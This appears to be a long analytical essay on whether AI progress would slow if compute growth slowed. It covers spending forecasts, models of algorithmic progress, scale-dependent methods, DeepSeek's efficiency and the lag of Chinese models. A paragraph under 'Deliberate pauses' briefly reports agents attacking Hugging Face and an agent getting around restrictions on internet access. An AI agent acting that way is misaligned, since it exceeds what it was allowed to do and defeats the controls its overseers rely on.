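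| Yearly growth in spending after 2026 | Spending in 2029 | Share of US output | Yearly growth in compute purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $4.0 trillion | 11% | 2.3-fold |
| 59% | $2.9 trillion | 8% | 2.1-fold |
| 40% | $2.0 trillion | 6% | 1.8-fold |
| 0% | $0.7 trillion | 2% | 1.3-fold |

In the top row, four companies would be spending the equivalent of about a ninth of US GDP. Yet spending would have to stay close to that row for installed computing power to keep growing 2.3-fold a year, as *AI in 2030* projects. Faster improvement in chips would reduce the required spending only somewhat. If computing power per dollar rose 1.4-fold a year, spending would still have to grow about 64% a year, reaching $3.2 trillion in 2029.

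Revenue has grown quickly too, and the companies point to it when investors complain. Google also says demand for its data centres exceeds supply, according to Business Standard. Its cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion, for combined growth of 59%. Three more years at that rate would bring their combined revenue to about $1.2 trillion a year, still less than a third of $4 trillion.

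The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because Google and Meta also use AI to sell advertising, and a data centre earns money for years after its owner has paid for it. But a good part of cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI, and running the data centres costs money. Amazon expects that its cloud business will take five to ten years to reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue.

*AI in 2030* is more optimistic. It projects that the cluster for the largest model of 2030 will cost about $200 billion. AI laboratories' revenues had been roughly tripling each year, and will reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continues. Epoch AI also found that spending plans were consistent with the trend until at least 2028. It names investment as the largest uncertainty, and says growth could falter if capabilities stalled and companies shifted their spending towards serving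 their existing models cheaply.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, argued in 2025 that funding could not sustain the pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, such as an AI company earning something like a trillion dollars a year. The largest training system of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion, and he expected the largest of 2026 to cost $22–28 billion. Costs were growing about 2.35-fold a year, while computing power grew 3.55-fold. On this trend, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considered implausible.

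Once funding stops growing, training systems can grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, which Nesov estimates at about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years, until 2050. This assumes the largest system's cost stays constant for two decades, which is unlikely because the companies would still get richer. In the discussion that followed, Nesov accepted growth of about 1.55-fold a year, which would bring the date forward to around 2045. But chips might improve more slowly if AI chip sales stopped growing, because those sales pay for much of the research that makes chips better.

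The $140 billion that Nesov found barely plausible for 2028 now looks easier to reach, since Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. The $770 billion system for 2030 still looks out of reach, because it would cost more than all four companies together plan to spend in 2026. The growth of individual training runs hasn't visibly slowed. *model size scaling in 2023 2031* puts the largest pre-training run at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and expects 2 × 10^28 in 2028. That is a 15-fold increase in two years, or nearly fourfold a year, though the 2026 figure is a guess because developers don't disclose how much compute those models used.

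Forecasts for 2027 already imply slower percentage growth. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely invest a trillion dollars, about 37% more than in 2026. Bank of America's estimate for the largest data-centre companies, reported by LaC News24, goes up to $1,163 billion, which would be 59% more if it covers the same four. The increase in dollars might still exceed that of 2026. SpaceX also plans to raise its investment, from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. If the companies invest all this money, growth in compute will remain high through 2027, and the financial limit will become serious in 2028 or 2029.

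### A slowdown that forecasters expected in 2022

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record, and the one by Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is old enough to check. They started from a trend OpenAI published in 2018, in which the compute used to train record-setting models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. If that trend continued at the prices of the time, the largest training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

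They found a similar limit for chips. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 training one model would occupy every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They also thought that splitting a model over thousands of chips would cause congestion as the chips exchanged results. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, "and certainly well before 2026", and suspected that it already had.

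Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, less than half the old rate, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described slower growth early in the decade. But even at the slower rate, training compute increased 10,000-fold. Lohn and Musser had estimated that a model they called GPT-4, a hundred times the size of GPT-3, would cost about $200 million and take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, to train. OpenAI released the real GPT-4 little more than a year later, having trained it with roughly half that much compute.

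Because they expected progress after the break to "rely more on algorithmic innovation" than on greater use of compute, they urged governments to invest in talented researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power. Better methods did become important, but developers kept buying compute at a very high rate. A government that followed the advice in 2022 would have shifted its focus away from chips shortly before companies' spending on them rose sharply.

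The error may come partly from the trend, which was based on a handful of record-setting models from 2012 to 2018. Over the longer period since 2010, *AI in 2030* finds growth of four- to fivefold a year. More importantly, the arithmetic ruled out only one growth rate, and any lower rate remained possible. The $4 trillion calculation has the same weakness. It makes continued growth of 77% a year very unlikely, but spending could rise by 40% a year and reach $2 trillion in 2029. Compute purchases would then still grow about 1.8-fold a year.

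### Deliberate pauses

Developers might also slow down by choice. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, when an agent got around restrictions on internet access. That month Dario Amodei called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

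A pause of a few weeks would postpone the next large training run without reducing the compute available for it later, because the chips would remain in place and could be used for customers or other research in the meantime. A long pause, or a binding limit on the size of models, could also reduce total compute, since companies would have less reason to order new data centres. Fitzgerald expects a trillion dollars of spending in 2027 unless there is some serious "pacing" of the AI market.

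## If compute growth slows, does progress in methods slow with it?

Progress in methods would probably slow too, because researchers need compute to test new methods, and some methods help only in large training runs. How much it would slow is much less certain. In the simplest published model, it slows in step with compute growth, but that model leaves out research labour. Compute and methods have also grown together for so long that the historical record can't show how much one depends on the other.

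### A model in which methods follow compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI capability by time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

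They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Let e be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of A)

Growth here is logarithmic, so compute that doubles every year grows half as fast as compute that quadruples. For A, the efficiency of methods, they use the Jones equation, with experiment compute as the only research input. The growth of A then settles at λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If laboratories expand experiments and training at the same rate, the result is

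growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

If e, λ and β are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates, from which Whitfill et al. infer that e has been constant.

They estimate e at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values give a doubling time of just under seven months, close to the observed trend. If it grows twofold a year, the doubling time is nearly fourteen months.

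To check whether e is constant, they compared models that differ in size but use nearly the same methods, within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too little text for their size. But they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the largest models gained somewhat less than the slope predicts. They also concede that the test can't distinguish their model from others in which e is constant.

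The trend has since changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the earlier estimate of seven months. Epoch AI's figures for training compute show no matching acceleration, so the ratio between the two growth rates has not stayed constant. Reasoning models, which came into wide use during those years, may explain the change.

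### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which the press reported in 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one reason to expect this slowdown.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
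|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them has to come after the slowdown begins. If horizons keep doubling faster than they did before 2024, AI systems will pass more of these milestones before 2028, and the delays will be shorter. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays. If e falls as compute rises, which fits the largest Llama and Qwen models better, the estimated delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

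The model rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Labour doesn't appear in the research equation, so in the model even a million extra AI researchers would add nothing. The paper acknowledges this, and says its forecasts hold only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins.

In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a weight of 0.67 on labour. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues while compute growth halves, time-horizon growth falls by about 45%, compared with 50% when researchers are left out. Labour makes so little difference, despite its large weight, because it grows slowly and training compute also raises capability directly.

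AI labour could grow much faster than staff. If AI systems multiplied research labour tenfold a year and compute had been growing fourfold a year, then by the same formula, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon by only 28%. The extra labour would help less if labour and compute are complements.

### The first years after a slowdown

If compute growth slowed, progress in methods would at first continue at the same pace, because laboratories would still have as much compute for experiments as before. It would slow only as ideas became harder to find and research effort no longer grew fast enough to compensate.

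The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. Compute and methods each grow fourfold a year until compute growth drops to twofold. Research effort grows at the same rate as compute, and λ and β are both 0.5.

| Time since the slowdown | Growth of methods, per year | Growth of effective compute, per year | Share from ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 4.0× | 16× | 50% |
| Just after | 4.0× | 8× | 67% |
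| 1 year | 2.9× | 5.8× | 61% |
| 2 years | 2.5× | 5.0× | 57% |
| 5 years | 2.1× | 4.3× | 52% |
| 10 years | 2.0× | 4.0× | 50% |

The share of progress that comes from ideas jumps from 50% to 67% because compute contributes less, while new ideas come no faster than before. The share then gradually falls back as the shortage of new compute slows research. An observer in the first year might conclude that AI progress had come to depend on ideas and no longer needed much compute, even though the shortage was already starting to slow the ideas.

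Whitfill and his co-authors leave this adjustment out because they expect it to be quick. In the illustration, the share takes about 19 months to lose half of its initial rise, or ten months if λ and β are both 1. Over five years, methods improve about 106-fold in the illustration, compared with 32-fold if progress had slowed at once and about 1,000-fold on the old trend.

Ideas' share returns to 50% only because research effort grows no faster than compute. If labour had half the weight in research effort and kept growing fourfold a year, and the elasticity were 1, growth in methods would settle at 2.8-fold a year and ideas' share at 60%.

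A complete halt in research effort is a harsher case. With β at 0.5 and methods starting at fourfold growth a year, the improvement after t years is

(1 + 0.5 × ln 4 × t)²

After five years, methods have improved about 20-fold, instead of about 1,000-fold on the old trend, and are improving by only 36% a year. The five-year gain is about 8-fold if β is 1 and about 56-fold if β is 0.25. These figures assume that both experiment compute and labour stop growing. In most of the forecasts for the late 2020s, compute keeps growing, but more slowly.

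### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

The calculations so far assume that an idea helps by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it doesn't hold for the most important idea of the past decade.

That idea is the Transformer, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes text one token at a time. Gundlach and his co-authors took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components one by one with older versions, and measured how much more compute training then took to reach the same prediction error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured difference was only 7.9-fold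 because the improvements overlap.

Next they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. After they subtracted the error that no model can avoid, the Transformer's error scaled as compute to the power −0.093 and the LSTM's as compute to the power −0.067. On these curves, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a high level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A Transformer with several components from around 2017 improved with scale almost as steeply as the modern one, so the later refinements seem to help by about the same factor at every size.

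The balance between parameters and training text also matters more at large scale. Before the Hoffmann paper, developers followed a 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which was to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. The Kaplan and Hoffmann rules give similar results at around 10^20 FLOP and diverge above that.

Gundlach and his co-authors then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

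| Source of the gain | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the Transformer and the better balance, the two ideas whose value grows with compute. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, ideas from the same decade may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the estimated 32-fold gain from hardware.

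Some of what researchers measure as progress in methods is therefore growth in compute. Gundlach and his co-authors imagine a company that has no new ideas and trains the same modern recipe with more compute each year. Its methods would seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

If compute growth slowed, this kind of progress would slow without the lag in the illustration above, so the share of ideas would rise less from the start.

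Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of methods, A. If T is stuck at 100 and A is also 100, capability is 10,000. If researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 because the training runs are too small to use the better methods. Under the usual formula, A times T, capability would rise tenfold.

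Lack of compute may also prevent researchers from noticing good ideas. An idea that helps by 10% in a small test and tenfold in a huge run looks unremarkable to anyone who can do only the small test. Gundlach and his co-authors add that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale.

### How solid the evidence on scale is

The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest runs used around 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure.

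The share from the two scale-dependent ideas has been steadier. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the group behind the paper, put it at 91% for the larger budgets of 2025. The two ideas still accounted for most of the gain in the tests with different exponents. But the LSTM might have done better with more tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published little about scaling LSTMs.

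Anson Ho and colleagues reached a different result in 2024. They allowed the exponents in their formula to change over time and found that the changes were negligible, so they left them out of the main estimate. In their data on published models, though, a method that works better at large scale is hard to distinguish from one that works better at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues avoided that problem by training old and new architectures at the same scales, which makes their evidence stronger on this point even though their runs were small. Ho has since broadly accepted their argument about scale.

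The experiments may understate the effect. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) looks at mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and his co-authors credited this design with a constant twofold gain, a figure they took from the literature. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

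Forethought also calculates how much methods would have improved without growth in compute, using figures that differ slightly from those in the current paper. Between 2017 and 2025, methods improved 21,400-fold at the compute budgets developers used, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 brought perhaps another tenfold gain.

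All of this concerns pre-training, but much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Small models may succeed too rarely to learn much this way, so Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, but nobody has measured this properly. Some methods become less useful with scale. One study that Forethought cites found that filtering the training data helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

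It is also possible that researchers found ideas for large runs because large runs got the funding. Cunningham and his co-authors point out that a laboratory has little reason to look for methods it can't afford to use, and couldn't test them if it found them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for ways to get more out of the runs they had, as university groups already do. Progress at constant compute would then be faster than its past rate suggests, since few well-funded laboratories have ever had to work that way.

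Researchers would probably redirect their efforts like this, but it's hard to say how much they would find. The 13-month doubling time can't settle this because it describes runs of 10^18 FLOP, a tiny fraction of what frontier developers use, and depends on one exceptional invention. Forethought makes a similar point about the future. If each level of compute opens up its own set of possible ideas, the ideas available to a laboratory with today's clusters could be much richer or poorer than those available in 2018.

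Whether progress in methods depends on compute also affects how well limits on AI development would work. Forethought considers a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would restrict research on methods too, because better methods would otherwise let developers keep building more capable systems under the cap. If most ideas need ever larger runs to be useful, the cap would limit capabilities for longer and the restrictions on research would be less necessary.

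### Losing nine tenths of the compute

A sudden cut in compute differs from slower growth because the laboratory must give up experiments it was already running. A 2026 analysis based on the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI research develops as AI systems take over more of it, estimates that a company that lost 90% of its R&D compute would progress about six times more slowly than if its compute had stayed at the old level. That is the median estimate, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8, and it assumes the company cuts compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs in the same proportion.

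The model treats a company's best AI system as the product of one long training run. How much each FLOP contributes depends on the methods in use at the time, so a new idea makes future training more effective but doesn't improve existing AI systems. On the day of the cut, the company keeps the systems it has, but progress falls to a tenth of its old pace. The pace then partly recovers, because methods continue to improve and each remaining FLOP achieves more.

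A short calculation gives the slowdown after this recovery. Let N be the factor by which progress slows. The company has a tenth of the training compute but takes N times as long to reach a given capability, so it spends N/10 as much compute on the way. To get there it needs methods 10/N times as efficient. Better methods are harder to find, which slows research by a further factor of (10/N)^β. If the loss of experiments and AI researchers by itself slows research by a factor k, then

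N = k × (10/N)^β

With k = 4 and β = 1, N is about 6.3, near the median in the simulations. If ideas did not get harder to find, N would equal k. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, better methods could make up for almost none of the lost training compute, and N would approach 10.

The timing of the cut matters only a little. If it comes two years before AI systems can take over coding, the median slowdown is about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about how fast methods improve today.

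Companies sometimes start a new training run from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the compute. The analysis leaves this out, so by its own account the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger. It also assumes that each 1% cut in compute slows research by the same percentage across the whole tenfold range. Holding fixed the shares of compute that go to experiments, AI researchers and training tends to overstate the slowdown, since a company short of compute could move chips to wherever they help most.

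The sixfold figure is not independent evidence that methods need compute. Experiment compute accounts for almost all of the simulated research effort during the period that matters, and the estimate of its effect today comes from a poll of AI researchers. Someone who thinks clever researchers could manage with far fewer experiments would choose a smaller k and get a smaller slowdown.

### Separating cause from coincidence

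Compute has grown steadily for years, but so have staff, investment and the number of published papers. Any of these could replace compute in the argument of Whitfill and his co-authors and fit the trend about equally well. If growth in staff was the real cause of better methods, a slowdown in compute alone would not slow progress in methods. But if compute slowed for lack of money, staff growth would probably slow too, and the forecast would be about right even though its explanation was partly wrong.

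Their own central estimate of progress in methods is 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the historical data leave the rate very uncertain.

To separate the causes, Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare what the teams achieve. They admit this would be expensive. Varying the number of AI agents instead of people would cost less, and asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would cost less still. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are complements, and a shortage of compute would badly slow progress in methods. Managers' guesses are weaker evidence than an experiment, especially when the managers are competing for chips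 and may overstate how much more compute would help.

The most useful test of scale-dependent ideas would be to train models of several sizes with several generations of methods, in runs much larger than those of Gundlach et al. Laboratories probably have some of these results already, since they test new methods on small models before committing to a large run.

A real slowdown would provide evidence too, but slowly. In the illustration above, annual growth in methods falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold after two years. Current estimates of progress at the frontier range from about threefold to tenfold, so a change of that size could easily go unnoticed. AI systems will probably also be doing more of the research by then, which could hide the effect of scarcer compute. Laboratories that work with much less compute than the leaders already offer a comparison.

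## Can better ideas make up for missing compute?

Better ideas can partly make up for a shortage of compute. Chinese laboratories with around a tenth of the leaders' compute release models that are typically four to seven months behind. But much of that efficiency comes from copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' outputs. The leaders have nobody ahead of them to learn from, and no laboratory has yet shown that new ideas could sustain the current pace of progress at the frontier while compute grows slowly.

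### The "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who helped create GPT-3, now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thought it was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

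Sutskever argues that pre-training data is finite, so developers can't keep relying on more text and more compute. He also doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people do. For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone grading each attempt. He thinks the success of scaling led everyone to work on the same thing, which left "more companies than ideas".

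He argues that compute has become so plentiful that researchers may not need much more of it to prove an idea, which is different from claiming that scarcity produces ideas. In the 1990s, he says, researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too small to prove them convincingly. By 2017, no experiment in the original Transformer paper needed more than 64 chips, which he equates with roughly two of today's. If he is right, ideas are already the binding constraint on research, and slower growth in compute would do research little harm.

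Patel objected that the Transformer became dominant only after people had tested it with more and more compute. A lab with fifty ideas needs a way to find out which one is the next Transformer. Sutskever agreed with the history. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which strengthens the objection because a small test would have understated the advantage.

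Patel also pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their research compute among many projects and products. He has an obvious interest in this view, because his company has to compete with less compute. Even so, he accepts that building the best system takes a lot of compute. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

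In 2024, Sutskever had already announced a return to "the age of wonder and discovery". Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl replied in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024) that it was premature to declare scaling dead. Progress has been fast since then. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129 in November 2024 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. Much of that rise came from reasoning models, a new idea that developers then scaled up, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

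### Declining returns to scale

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, according to DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the essay. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker had already asked whether bigger models are always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, a 2024 essay about laws that regulate models by their training compute.

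She attributes much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as teaching models to follow instructions or reason step by step. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training error, not how well a model will do on real tasks.

The comparisons between small and large models are weaker evidence than they look. The small models are newer, so their results show that methods improved, but the same methods could have improved a large model too. Parameter counts also exaggerate the difference in compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent models train on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Hoffmann rule recommends. An 8-billion-parameter model trained that way uses about as much compute as a 36-billion-parameter model that follows the rule.

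Hooker's point about scaling laws makes the benefit of extra compute harder to predict, but not necessarily small. She expects some future gains to come from using more compute to answer questions (inference). But *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a model in which performance stays the same if training compute doubles and inference compute halves. If that is right, adding inference compute brings the same declining returns as adding training compute.

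Declining returns to compute reduce the harm from a fixed shortage, since a laboratory with a tenth of the compute loses much less than nine tenths of the capability. But they also mean that compute has to keep multiplying to deliver steady gains, so progress slows when compute growth slows.

### What DeepSeek saved

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models and many of its methods, is the best-known example of a laboratory achieving more with less compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. The smaller, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion of its 284 billion.

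Most of the new methods reduce the computation and memory needed for long inputs. A standard Transformer compares each new token with every earlier one and stores a record of each in the KV cache. V4 compresses the records of neighbouring tokens into one. Some layers compress lightly and use only the most relevant records, while others compress heavily and use all of them. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%.

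Those savings apply to running the models on very long inputs, so they don't show how much less compute pre-training needed. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per training token. For V4-Flash, which trained on 32 trillion tokens, that gives roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most of its benchmarks, so DeepSeek got a somewhat better base model with about 40% less compute.

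V4-Pro used nearly four times as much compute as V4-Flash by the same rule. V4-Flash can match it on reasoning if it runs longer on each problem, but it has less knowledge and does worse on the hardest multi-step tasks. DeepSeek had the same methods available for both models and still got a better one by using more compute.

A shortage of compute may have encouraged some of this work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that laboratories short of compute take more risks on unusual methods, partly because a failed run costs the leaders much more. But DeepSeek also relied on ideas from elsewhere. V4 is still a Transformer, and DeepSeek trained it with Muon, an optimiser (a rule for adjusting parameters) that other researchers had published. V4 also uses a modified version of Hyper-Connections, an earlier design for passing signals between layers. DeepSeek found that the original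 often became unstable with many layers, so it added a mathematical constraint that stops the signals from growing.

The Chinese companies don't describe their progress as a replacement for scale. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a September 2026 model, DeepSeek presents a cheaper and more capable system as a starting point for "continued scaling efforts". Z.ai wrote that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and it kept the previous base model. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, which Epoch AI connects with export controls and China's weaker chip production. Neither company says outright in these remarks whether chips or ideas held it back, but both plan to scale or have just done so.

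A compute shortage has also changed plans at the frontier. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI did not have enough compute by summer 2025 to scale up pre-training another tenfold. It therefore released GPT-5 as a reasoning model with less pre-training than its predecessor. This is probably the best example of a leading lab getting around a shortage with a new method, though OpenAI was still buying much more compute for experiments at the time.

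### How far the followers trail

Many of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese companies with limited compute, so they offer a way to measure the gap. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 ECI points. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by about 8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which suggests a longer delay than four months. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

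Epoch AI's data also include estimates of training compute:

| Model | Released | Training compute, in FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
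| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 using less than a hundredth of the compute, although Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. The scores are uncertain by several points, so small differences between them mean little.

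Tests of hacking ability give similar lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covered two Chinese models in its July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In a 32-step network attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

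AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested more general skills and found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

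### Why a short lag is weak evidence

A laboratory with less compute than the leader can stay close behind without better ideas, because capability rises slowly with compute while the frontier moves quickly. Ho and colleagues model capability as C = k · ln F + b, where F is training compute and k is 0.168. In this formula, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods is k × ln 10, or about 0.39 units, less capable. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.69 units a year since April 2024, so the laboratory would be nearly seven months behind.

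To be only four months behind, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to use it about 2.5 times as efficiently as the leader. With the values of k that the three Llama families imply, the required advantage ranges from almost none to about 3.4-fold. The lag in months also depends on the leaders' speed. If frontier progress slowed by half, the same tenfold shortage would put a follower more than 13 months behind.

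Laboratories that trail the leaders can get an advantage of this size from them. Epoch AI considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of the compute might compete, by inventing better methods, copying them, or training on the outputs of stronger models. It doubts that such laboratories invent faster, because modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI concedes that these inventions may not have required much compute, but companies with a lot of compute can also afford talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

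Copying can be quick even when the original developer has published little. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used roughly half the training compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sees the same cycle in language models, where a frontier laboratory jumps ahead with a new approach and others then work out the key advances and close the gap.

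Copying also spares a follower many failed experiments, though the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai show that it still has to run many experiments of its own. Leaders can copy too: OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers and use the methods on many more chips, which leaves the ratio of compute between the two companies unchanged.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, favours the follower much more. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of output from its R1 model to improve smaller models from Alibaba. One with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute several-fold without closing it. That would be enough to explain the 2.5-fold advantage above. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot,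 the maker of Kimi, of training on Claude's outputs. American companies now want the US government to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

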